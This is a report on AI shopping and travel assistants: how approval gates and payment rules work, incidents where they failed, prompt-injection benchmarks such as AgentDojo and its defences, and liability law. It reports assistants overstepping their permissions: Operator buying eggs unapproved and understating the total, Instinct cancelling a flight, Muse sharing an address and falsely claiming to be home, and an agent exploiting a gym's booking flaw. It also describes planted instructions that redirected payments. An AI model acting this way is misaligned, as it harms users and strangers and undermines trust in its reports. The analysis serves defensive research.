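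Evidence on AI assistants is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, approved 93% of permission requests. Some users may have approved requests without reading them, but most of the requests may also have deserved approval. To tell the difference, researchers would have to insert some requests that users should reject and count how many users reject.

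A request to pay 320 dollars probably gets more attention than a list of app permissions, because the cost is obvious and people buy flights less often than they install apps. But a fingerprint only shows that the phone's owner approved the purchase, and they may not have checked the date. In the SRI demonstration, a caller said "that is correct yes" to a trip to the wrong city, and asking for a fingerprint would not have caught the mistake.

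An assistant that asks permission for every search and seat map uses up attention the traveller needs for reviewing the payment. It could search freely within its permissions, then ask once before paying, showing the exact flight and total. Software can check in advance for errors people tend to miss, such as a return date before the departure date, and point them out.

### What developers tell the model to do

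The checks described so far work outside the language model, but developers also give their models rules about when to act and when to ask. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has included rules on agreed limits to a model's autonomy since September 2025. These limits cover the subgoals a model may pursue, the side effects it may cause, such as spending money, and the access it may use. They also need a time limit or something similar, so that the model doesn't keep running up costs unless someone renews its permission. Within these limits, the model should keep side effects small and tell the user about significant ones, especially if they are irreversible.

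Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives more weight to the time lost to interruptions. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting for a person, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. But it should take special care with potentially destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before them. This suggests that Claude should compare airfares without asking, then stop for confirmation before paying for a nonrefundable ticket.

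Under the constitution, if an approval reaches Claude through another AI agent that has no authority to approve the action itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval. It should also check consequential approvals against other available information. For example, if a travel-planning agent tells a payment agent based on Claude that the traveller has accepted the 360-dollar fare, the payment agent should look for evidence of that. A payment system that rejects any payment without the traveller's own signature doesn't have to rely on the planning agent's report.

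A model can also notice problems that a payment check would miss. If the traveller mentioned a wedding at noon on Saturday and then approved a flight landing at three that afternoon, the payment would match the approval, but the model could ask whether the traveller had chosen the wrong flight. It might also forget the wedding, or skip the question if the traveller tells it to hurry. The traveller would then have a useless ticket, but an external check could still stop the airline from charging 40 dollars more than the agreed price.

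## What goes wrong when assistants carry out transactions?

Exact approvals and spending limits would have prevented some of the mistakes assistants have made with real money and bookings. Most of these mistakes became public because the people affected posted about them or told a reporter. Their accounts show what can go wrong but not how often, since nobody counted the transactions that went smoothly.

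Many assistants also fail before they buy anything. In *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel*, Wright (2026) found that Muse, Meta's personal agent, "still gets hung up on some basic tasks". OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT shop for a particular item, was prone to errors, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI retired it in March 2026. An unwanted booking can do much more harm than a failed one, which mostly wastes the traveller's time.

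### Misread requests

A question about cancelling a flight uses most of the same words as an order to cancel it. *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (Direct Message News, 2026) describes a user who asked Instinct, a personal assistant used by text message, to look up a flight's cancellation terms. Instinct cancelled the flight, reportedly before showing what that would cost. The evidence is the user's post on X.

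Apollo-1 requires the user to approve the exact reservation and refund. If Instinct had done the same, the user would have seen a confirmation request they had no reason to expect, and could have refused it. A wrong date or passenger is harder to catch this way, because the request looks much like the one the traveller is waiting for.

An assistant can also misread a web page. In *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), which appears in the AI Incident Database, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post describes testing Operator, an OpenAI agent with its own web browser, in February 2025. He asked it to find a cheaper internet plan than his current one, which cost 68 dollars a month, and it reported one for 13 dollars. Fowler was suspicious and checked the browser window, where the page showed "-$13", meaning 13 dollars less than he was paying. When he asked for the full price,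 Operator gave the right total and reported that it would go up by 16 dollars after an introductory period.

This kind of error weakens rules about price. A limit of 20 dollars a month would have allowed a plan that cost about 55, because the rule would have checked Operator's incorrect figure. An airline's own assistant can take the fare from the airline's database, but a personal assistant that uses web pages often has to read the price off the page.

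The loss can also be much larger than the ticket price. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) lists fare differences, change fees, replacement lodging and ground transport among the possible costs of a bad booking. If the assistant books a hotel for the wrong weekend and a last-minute room costs three times as much, a refund of the original charge leaves most of the loss uncovered.

### Actions that nobody approved

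Fowler also asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to his grocery delivery accounts so that it could search them, which also gave it access to the cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order, so it moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later he got an alert on his phone that he had bought a dozen eggs.

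| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| A dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| Total | $31.43 |

Operator told Fowler about the purchase only afterwards and gave too low a total, $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees. OpenAI had intended Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It also promised to get better at detecting when the model should ask, so the safeguard evidently depended at least partly on the model's own judgement. A check outside the model that also covered saved cards would have stopped the purchase, because Fowler had not approved it.

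Similar complaints continued in 2026. Direct Message News reports that a man in Los Angeles had to pay a $200 cancellation fee after Instinct made a restaurant booking he had not authorised. According to the AI Incident Database's *Instinct*, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton reported on 21 August 2026 that Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The email was harmless, but she disconnected Instinct from her account. Instinct's maker, Spear Street Technology, later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

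Disconnecting an assistant may not end its access to data it has already collected. Claire Vo, who founded an AI product, disconnected Instinct from her Google account, but three hours later it summarised some of her old emails from copies it had kept. An assistant that stores passport numbers or loyalty account details could also keep using them after a traveller withdraws permission.

In some cases the assistant went beyond the permission the user had given. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* describes how Matt Robb, a tech reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle messages from people who wanted to buy his used keyboard. Muse accepted an offer below his asking price and sent the buyer his address. When the buyer arrived and wrote that he was outside, Muse replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit. Robb says he then told Muse to stop sharing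 his address, but it gave the address out again when he tested it with friends.

Ordinary software could have enforced two of the limits Robb wanted by comparing each offer with a minimum price and blocking any message that contained his address until he approved it. It would have had much more trouble catching the false statement "Yep I'm here!", because the wording is ordinary.

Agreements made in conversation are a particular problem because they may not involve a payment at the time. CommBox's *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval. Here’s What That Means* retells a New York Times story about an agent that was helping its user get a meeting at Davos. The agent contacted people, negotiated, and agreed to a 31,000-dollar sponsorship that the user had not approved. CommBox sells customer service software and is reporting the story second-hand, so the details may be unreliable. But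 if the agent made the agreement by message, a check on card payments would not have caught it. The user would have needed a rule that stopped the agent from accepting any offer, and software can't reliably recognise every way of accepting one.

An unapproved action can also harm a stranger. In August 2026, an agent running on Claude reportedly used a security flaw in a Melbourne gym's booking system to cancel another member's reservation, which moved the agent's owner up the waiting list. The source is an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026). It is easy to write a rule that lets an assistant cancel only its owner's bookings, but the gym's system should have enforced that limit for everyone.

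### Duplicates after a retry

If the connection fails during a payment, an assistant may try again and buy a second ticket. People have long made this mistake too, but an assistant can retry within a second and may do so while its owner is asleep.

The usual way to prevent a repeated request from creating a duplicate booking is to attach a unique key to the request, but a personal assistant that fills in a web form may have no way to send one. It would then have to check for an existing booking before trying again, and a rule can require that check.

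Unique keys don't stop repeated attempts when each one is a new request. Direct Message News reports that another Instinct user temporarily lost access to his account with Resy, a restaurant booking service, after Instinct flooded the service with reservation attempts. A cap on the number of attempts would have prevented that.

### Bad purchases that break no rule

If Fowler had asked Operator to buy the eggs and set a limit of 40 dollars, the same order would have passed every check but still been a poor purchase. Experiments with simulated shops are better evidence of this problem than individual stories, because the researchers know which products were on offer.

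Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, rating, reviews and labels to measure how much each affected AI agents' choices. All the models favoured products in the top row, but they preferred different columns. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to pick ones the shop endorsed. The researchers also found that small changes an AI agent made to a seller's product descriptions could substantially increase the seller's share of purchases.

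In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The best models came close to the best possible outcome when the search tool gave them ideal results, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly tended to accept the first offer, so a quick reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better offer did.

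Dishonest businesses in the simulation invented credentials or customers, or planted instructions in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, but the planted instructions redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest businesses. Both studies used models that are now at least a year old, and the large difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o suggests that results for current models could be quite different.

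For a traveller, this could mean paying 320 dollars for the flight at the top of the list when an equally good one further down costs 290. The payment would match the approval and stay within the limit, so a gate wouldn't block it. A core that chooses the flight itself could do better, since software can sort every suitable flight by total price, regardless of where it appears on the page. Talk'n'Travel ranked flights in roughly this way 26 years ago. But the traveller has to state their preferences precisely enough for software to use them, and the software still depends on the seller's description of the flight.

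### Fraudulent sellers

An assistant that ranks offers by price would put a fake shop with a low price first. In *Scamlexity* (2025), the security company Guardio Labs tested whether an assistant would buy from such a shop. It built a fake Walmart site and told Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In others it stopped, or left the checkout to the user. This inconsistency is itself a problem, though a few runs on one site can't show how often Comet would be fooled, and Guardio has an interest in finding such failures because it sells protection against scams.

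A rule can restrict payments to sellers on an approved list. This works fairly well for flights, because there are few enough airlines that a traveller can name the ones they would use. It works less well for guesthouses or second-hand keyboards, because most honest sellers would not be on any list. The software also has to check the seller's verified identity, because a fraudster can copy the name on the page.

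Good records help mainly after the purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that when someone disputes a transaction, Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what information each party received. This may help establish that a seller lied, but it doesn't get the money back.

### Planted instructions and AgentDojo

Prompt injection differs from the other harms because someone is deliberately trying to take over the assistant. A traveller might ask for a summary of their hotel emails, one of which contains text intended to make the assistant send money elsewhere. This can happen even if the traveller did nothing wrong, the hotel is real, and the model read the request correctly.

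Researchers often measure the danger with AgentDojo, a test published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024. It gives an assistant simulated tools in four settings: a bank, a travel service, an office and the messaging program Slack. Each setting has ordinary tasks for a user, such as paying a bill, and separate goals for an attacker, such as receiving a payment. While the assistant works on a user's task, it reads material containing text meant to make it carry out an attacker's goal. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the assistant completed the user's task, the attacker's goal, both or neither.

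The assistant also does the ordinary tasks without an attack. This second score is essential because an assistant could resist every attack by refusing every task. Without a defence, Gemma 4 26B, the small model used in the *NOMOS* tests, did what the attacker wanted in 7% to 70% of cases, depending on the setting.

### What the defences cost

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with rules that use its event graph to trace which actions depend on untrusted text. The rules reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%. However, the assistant also completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks, with its completion rate falling from 83.7% to 62.5%.

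This loss is large, and much of it probably comes from FORGE's cautious tracing, which lets a single outside document make many later actions suspect. Even so, Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE preserved substantially more useful work than an existing method for tracking the flow of information, with about the same security.

*NOMOS* used narrower rules on the banking tasks. The main one allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or the account has paid that recipient before. Three rules were enough to deal with nine attack goals, because seven of the nine depended on whether the user had named the target. None of the 288 attacks got money into the attacker's account, whereas 46.5% did without the gate. In four of the tasks alone, the model made 37 calls that would have paid the attacker, and the gate refused them.

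When there was no attack, the assistant completed 70.8% of banking tasks with the gate, down from 79.2% without it. That is four fewer successes in 48 attempts (16 tasks, three attempts each), which could be due to chance. During attacks, the user's own task succeeded slightly more often with the gate, 67.4% against 64.9%.

The NOMOS researchers also ran Progent, a system in which a language model writes permissions for each request and ordinary software enforces them. They tested both systems with the same model, tasks and attacks.

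| Defence | Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS | Banking tasks | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Progent, run by the NOMOS researchers | Banking tasks | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| Progent, its developers' own figures | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |

Only the NOMOS row and the first Progent row come from the same experiment. Their difference in ordinary tasks is not statistically significant, and the researchers were comparing their own product with a competitor's. Progent also did much better in its own developers' tests, possibly because those tests used a stronger model. The FORGE row can't be ranked against the others because its test started from a far lower rate of successful attacks.

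Another system, CaMeL, tracks what each piece of data may be used for, and it stopped every attack when used with some models. It also lowered the task completion rate by 3 to 32 points across six configurations. A company therefore can't assume that a defence will interfere as little with its own model and tasks as it did in a published test.

AgentDojo counted no successful attacks against NOMOS, but in 8 of the 288 cases the assistant still made a payment that the planted text had asked for, sending it to somebody the user had paid before. These didn't count as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing. The policy still allowed the user's money to go somewhere they had not chosen.

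In the other three settings, at most 3.6% of attacks succeeded with the gate. Some of the successful travel attacks only aimed to change what the assistant told the user, so the gate had no tool call to block. A traveller who trusts a planted hotel recommendation might then approve the booking, which would pass every later check.

The quality of the rules mattered here too. For these three settings, the researchers added a check on whether each compiled rule could get the information it needed. Between 2% and 14% of attacks succeeded through a tool call when the rules were compiled without this check, compared with less than 1% when they were compiled with it.

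### The bill that defeats a simple rule

In one of the banking tasks, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file. The account number appears only in that file, because the user doesn't mention it and has never paid the account before. NOMOS refuses the payment whether the number is genuine or an attacker has planted a different one, so the user's money is safe but the bill remains unpaid.

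If the rule were changed to allow payments to accounts that appear in a file the user mentioned, it would also allow payments to the attacker's account. The rule checks where an account number came from, and the legitimate number and the attacker's number are in the same file.

| Payment | Only accounts the user named or has paid before | Also accounts found in the user's files |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, to the usual landlord | Allowed | Allowed |
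| A genuine bill from a new company | Blocked | Allowed |
| A payment to an attacker's account planted in the file | Blocked | Allowed |
| A payment the attacker wants, to the usual landlord | Allowed | Allowed |

Neither version gives the right answer in all four rows, and adjusting the wording would not help. The second row differs from the third in whether the account belongs to the company owed the money, and nothing in the file can establish that.

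Progent has the opposite problem. It bases its permissions on the request, and a request to pay a bill "like last month" contains no account number, so the permissions can't specify who may receive the money. Twelve of the sixteen attacks that got past it involved two tasks of this kind. NOMOS reports a similar problem: apart from one travel rule, its gate interfered with legitimate tasks only when the assistant had to find the recipient or other target by reading.

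Many travel tasks require the assistant to find out from an email where to send money. For example, a guesthouse may email an invoice with its bank details, or a tour operator may change its payment account. Buying a flight from a known airline through its own booking system is fairly easy because the assistant doesn't need to get the payment details from an email.

The assistant can get the missing fact from another source. The bank could confirm that the account belongs to the company on the bill, or the assistant could ask the user. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in its rules. It forbids some actions outright, but when the source of a value is uncertain, it can make the action wait until a further condition is met, such as the user's approval. Zhang and colleagues report that ActGov reduced successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark while preserving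 useful work.

ActGov has a language model answer narrow questions about the conversation, such as whether a value came from an untrusted source, and leaves the decision to ordinary software. An attacker may still influence those answers, because the model has to read the attacker's text to give them. Asking the user to approve a payment works only if the user can tell that the account number is wrong. A person who sees an unfamiliar account number next to a familiar company name will probably approve the payment unless they compare the number with an earlier invoice or call the company.

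### Which harms a rule-based core can stop

The table assumes that every action passes through the core. If the assistant can also use a saved card or send its own web requests, the core may miss any of these harms.

| Harm | Effect of a rule-based core | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Misread request, such as a wrong date or passenger | Limits | The core can show the exact details before acting, but the traveller has to notice the error |
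| Action the user never approved | Prevents for payments and bookings, limits for promises made in messages | Approval must cover the exact action, and software can't recognise every way of agreeing to something |
| Duplicate after a retry | Prevents if the seller's system recognises repeated requests, otherwise limits | Without a unique key, the core has to look for an existing booking first |
| Bad purchase that breaks no rule | Mostly misses | A spending limit caps the loss, and a core that ranks the options itself can avoid some poor choices |
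| Fraudulent seller | Limits | A list of approved sellers keeps out most fakes, along with honest sellers who are not on it |
| Prompt injection | Prevents payments to unknown accounts, misses some payments to known ones and misleading advice | The rules need reliable information about who the recipient is |

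## Who is responsible, and may a company refuse to deal with an assistant?

No rule-based core prevents every harm, and an assistant may still book a ticket for the wrong Saturday or cancel a trip by mistake. The airline will usually bear the cost if the assistant is its own, but a traveller using their own assistant usually bears the loss first and then has to find someone to recover it from. Some companies refuse to deal with travellers' assistants at all, which lets them avoid both these disputes and some competition.

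### When the airline's chatbot is wrong

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided (Rivers, 2024). It concerns a chatbot that only answered a question. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website that day for a bereavement fare, a reduced price for people travelling because of a death in the family. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. However, the reply linked to a page where Air Canada said it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

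Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was one click away, but could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It also relied on its contract terms, but did not give the tribunal a copy.

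The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. The damages were 650.88 dollars, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the two flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. Interest and fees brought the award to 812.02 dollars.

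A small-claims decision does not bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The step may be even smaller, because somebody may well have written the chatbot's reply in advance. Air Canada never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released. On Rivers' reasoning, a company is just as responsible when its software reliably repeats a wrong rule as when a language model invents one.

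An airline may be in a worse position when its assistant acts than when it only gives information. If the assistant cancels a trip that the traveller meant to keep, the airline has failed to provide a flight it sold, which is a breach of contract. The traveller doesn't need to have relied on any statement and doesn't normally have to prove carelessness, although the airline's terms may limit the compensation.

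Mistakes in the traveller's favour are harder to settle. If the assistant cancels a basic economy ticket bought 30 hours earlier and confirms a full refund, the airline may want its money back. It would have to argue that the assistant had no power to agree to the refund, or that the refund was a mistake it can legally reverse. The first argument looks weak when the airline connected the assistant to its refund system. The second depends partly on what the traveller knew.

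### Contracts that no person reads

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts actions or responds to electronic records without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew what the programs did or what the resulting terms were. A person can also form a contract by dealing with a program, as when somebody buys a ticket on a website.

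The word "agent" is misleading here, because a human travel agent who exceeds their authority can be sued for it, but a program can't. The drafters' official comments treat the program as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that might learn from experience and change their own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

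So if a personal assistant buys a ticket for the wrong Saturday, the traveller probably has a contract with the airline. Section 10 of the act lets people avoid the effect of some errors they make when dealing with a company's program. It applies only if the program gave them no chance to correct the error, and they must report it promptly, return what they received, and not have benefited from it. The section is unlikely to help the traveller, because it covers a person's own errors and the assistant chose the wrong date. The drafters left machine errors to the general law of mistake. Most booking sites also show the details before payment, which gives the buyer a chance to correct them.

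The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, dealt with surprising behaviour more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no legal force until a country enacts it. It treats an automated system's action as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected result alone doesn't change this. However, the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

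Under this test, a traveller whose assistant buys the same seat twice has a fairly good argument, since the airline can see two tickets in one name on one flight. The argument is poor if the assistant picks the wrong Saturday, because nothing about the order looks odd to the airline. Explicit rules could help the traveller. If the assistant sends the airline a signed permission that excludes departures before 8 a.m. and then buys a 6 a.m. flight, the airline has been told that its customer did not want that ticket. It would not know about a preference the traveller had mentioned only in a chat with the assistant.

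### Whose knowledge counts?

The law of mistake often depends on what one party knew about the other's error, which is hard to apply when both parties use software. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices, and most of the orders on it disappeared. B2C2's program then fell back on a price its programmer had set for such an emergency, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software was closing the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, and it bought ether for them from B2C2 at about that price. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

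Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had made a fundamental mistake and B2C2 had known it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known that only somebody who was mistaken would ever accept such a price, and whether he had meant to profit from that. The court found that he had not. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 in case the market data failed. Quoine lost on the contract claim by four judges to one.

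The majority thought this approach suitable because B2C2's program was deterministic. It did only what the programmer had set it to do, and the same input always produced the same output. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's reasoning fits a rule-based core fairly well. If an airline's core refunds a ticket because someone typed 42 hours instead of 24, a court can ask who wrote the number, when, and what they knew. Apollo-1's record of each decision would help, since it shows which rule ran and on what facts. But a deciding core can combine permitted actions in an order nobody planned, such as an upgrade followed by a cancellation. The software is still deterministic, though its author may never have thought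 about the result.

Determinism seems to be the wrong test for a language model. An engineer can make a model deterministic by having it always choose the most likely next word, but nobody will have decided in advance how it should respond to a particular traveller's plea. The programmer's knowledge was relevant in *Quoine* because he had chosen the price himself. When a model chooses, a court could look at the company that deployed it, at whoever wrote its instructions or, as Lord Mance suggested, at what a reasonable person would have noticed. His test has the advantage of working for any kind of software.

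A gate such as FORGE falls between the two. The model proposes a refund and the gate lets it through, but whoever wrote the rule decided only that the policy did not forbid such a refund. That is weaker evidence of the company's intention than a price somebody typed in, though it may still show that the company had considered and accepted refunds of that kind.

### Who bears a mistaken payment?

Payment law protects people well against thieves but much less against their own assistants. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most 50 dollars when someone uses their credit card without authority. For debit cards and bank accounts, the limit is 50 dollars if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss. After that, it rises to 500 dollars, and a customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

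These limits cover unauthorised payments. A credit card payment is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit from it. If a traveller gives an assistant a card to buy a flight and it buys the wrong one, the bank can argue that the assistant had authority to buy a flight.

The rule for bank accounts and debit cards, Regulation E, is harsher still. Under its official commentary, a customer who gives a card to a family member or co-worker is fully liable if that person spends more than they were allowed to, until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. If the same rule covers assistants, a traveller who switches one off in its own app would also have to notify the bank.

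Both US rules refer to a "person" other than the customer, and software is not a person, so it isn't clear how they apply to an assistant. A court could treat the assistant as the customer's tool, in which case the customer made the payment. It could also treat the company behind the assistant as the person, in which case the customer gave that company access. Either way, the customer probably bears the loss. The outcome is less clear when planted text triggers the payment, because the attacker had no authority from anyone, but the request still came from software that the customer had let into the account.

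In the European Union, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. A record of the card's use does not by itself prove that the payer consented. However, a customer who was grossly negligent can be liable for the whole loss, and a bank might argue that giving an assistant a password was grossly negligent.

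EU rules also require strong authentication for most online payments, with a code tied to the amount and the seller. If the fare rises, the code stops working and the traveller has to approve the new total. The code is not tied to the flight, though, so payment for a 6 a.m. departure on the same airline at the same price would still go through.

| What happened | US credit card | US debit card or bank account | EU |
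|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card and buys a ticket | Traveller owes at most 50 dollars | Traveller owes 50 dollars, or more if they report it late | Bank refunds, though the traveller may owe up to 50 euros |
| The traveller approves the wrong flight and the assistant buys it | Traveller bears the loss | Traveller bears the loss | Traveller bears the loss |
| The assistant buys a ticket without asking first | Depends on the authority it had and on any benefit to the traveller | Traveller probably bears the loss after giving it access | Depends on what the traveller agreed with the bank |

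The third row describes Operator's purchase of eggs for Geoffrey Fowler. He could argue that he had authorised Operator only to search. His argument would be weaker if he had kept the eggs, because he would have benefited from the purchase.

A traveller who can't recover the money from the bank can try the airline or the company that made the assistant. Free cancellation within 24 hours is the simplest remedy where it applies, but the EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases does not cover flights. The assistant company's terms of service may limit what it owes. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover injuries, damaged property and destroyed data. They don't cover purely financial losses, and a wrong ticket is usually one of these.

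This arrangement gives the makers of personal assistants little financial reason to prevent mistakes, beyond keeping their customers. An airline pays for many of its own assistant's errors, so it has a direct reason to spend money on rules.

### United's ban

On 11 November 2026 United changed its contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept when they buy a ticket. The new clause, quoted in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026), prohibits using AI agents to "make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy any other service or product.

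The definition of an AI agent covers assistants and AI-enabled browsers that act autonomously or semi-autonomously, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". A traveller who uses an assistant therefore breaks the contract even if they check the flight, the price and the card before every purchase. The definition also covers discovering and searching for flights, so it includes assistants that only look things up. Schlappig points out that it could affect tools that search for seats available with frequent-flyer miles. It also seems to cover a blind traveller's use of an AI-enabled browser to complete a booking page.

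CBS News reports that United is restricting "unauthorized" third-party agents on its own website and app and through travel agencies and price-comparison services. Under that wording, United could still approve some agents. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* that United also reserved the right to cancel reservations made in breach of the ban.

United's stated reasons for the ban were the risk of shared passwords, the risk of unintended purchases, and the federal rules on check-in declarations. *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (Menon, 2026) also quotes United's policy page, where the airline accepts that AI can make travel easier but wants innovation to proceed "thoughtfully".

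These problems are real, but none requires such a broad ban. The rules on declarations justify keeping agents out of check-in but not out of ticket sales. The danger of shared passwords could justify banning password sharing, or issuing agents their own restricted keys. Unintended purchases are a good reason to require the traveller's approval, but United's clause applies even when the traveller has given it.

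United's commercial interests explain the breadth better. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst quoted by CBS News, said United didn't want another, potentially more powerful intermediary on top of Google, comparison sites and online travel agencies. Flight searches also cost airlines money, and agents can make many of them. Cross reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has openly said he wants to avoid a new intermediary. Menon reports that JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines worry that such intermediaries "could eventually seek compensation".

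An airline has a legitimate reason to worry about a company that controls which flights millions of travellers see. That company could charge airlines for a good position, and the airlines would probably pass some of the cost on to passengers. But travellers also find cheaper flights by comparing them. If every airline banned independent agents, travellers would have only the airlines' own assistants, which would not have to mention a voucher unless the passenger asked for compensation.

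### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US business can generally decide whom it deals with, within the limits of competition and discrimination law. The Department of Transportation can also act against unfair practices by airlines. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about what a company can do when an agent uses its site despite being refused.

Perplexity makes Comet, the AI browser that bought a watch from a fake shop in Guardio's test. Comet runs on the user's computer. When a user asks its assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the launch that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. Perplexity chose not to have Comet send a label showing websites that an AI agent was active. The label would have let Amazon block the agent.

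Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon's complaint described Perplexity's conduct as trespass with "code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025). On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The order never took full effect because the appeals court suspended it while considering the case.

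Chesney had relied on an earlier case in which Facebook sued Power Ventures, a company that displayed people's contacts from several social networks in one place. Power had its users' permission, but it continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the appeals court held it liable. If that reasoning applied to Perplexity, a company could use hacking law to exclude any agent just by sending a letter demanding that it stop.

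The appeals court overturned Chesney's order on 4 August. The hacking law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, considered who had accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon said Perplexity had, because Perplexity's servers directed the assistant. Perplexity replied that its servers never contacted Amazon's, and compared Comet to a browser that fills in a user's address at checkout. Smith agreed with Perplexity, reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" and that the user enters Amazon's site with the tool's help. The earlier case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers without examining the question.

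Smith was cautious partly because courts must read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused, and Amazon's interpretation could have made ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, but a shopper who chose to use Comet might not blame Amazon for that. Most of the security risks Amazon's expert described did not involve shopping websites.

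The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. But Smith decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this point with the evidence so far. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its assistant does, and whether more control over the assistant would change the answer. In a footnote, he added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

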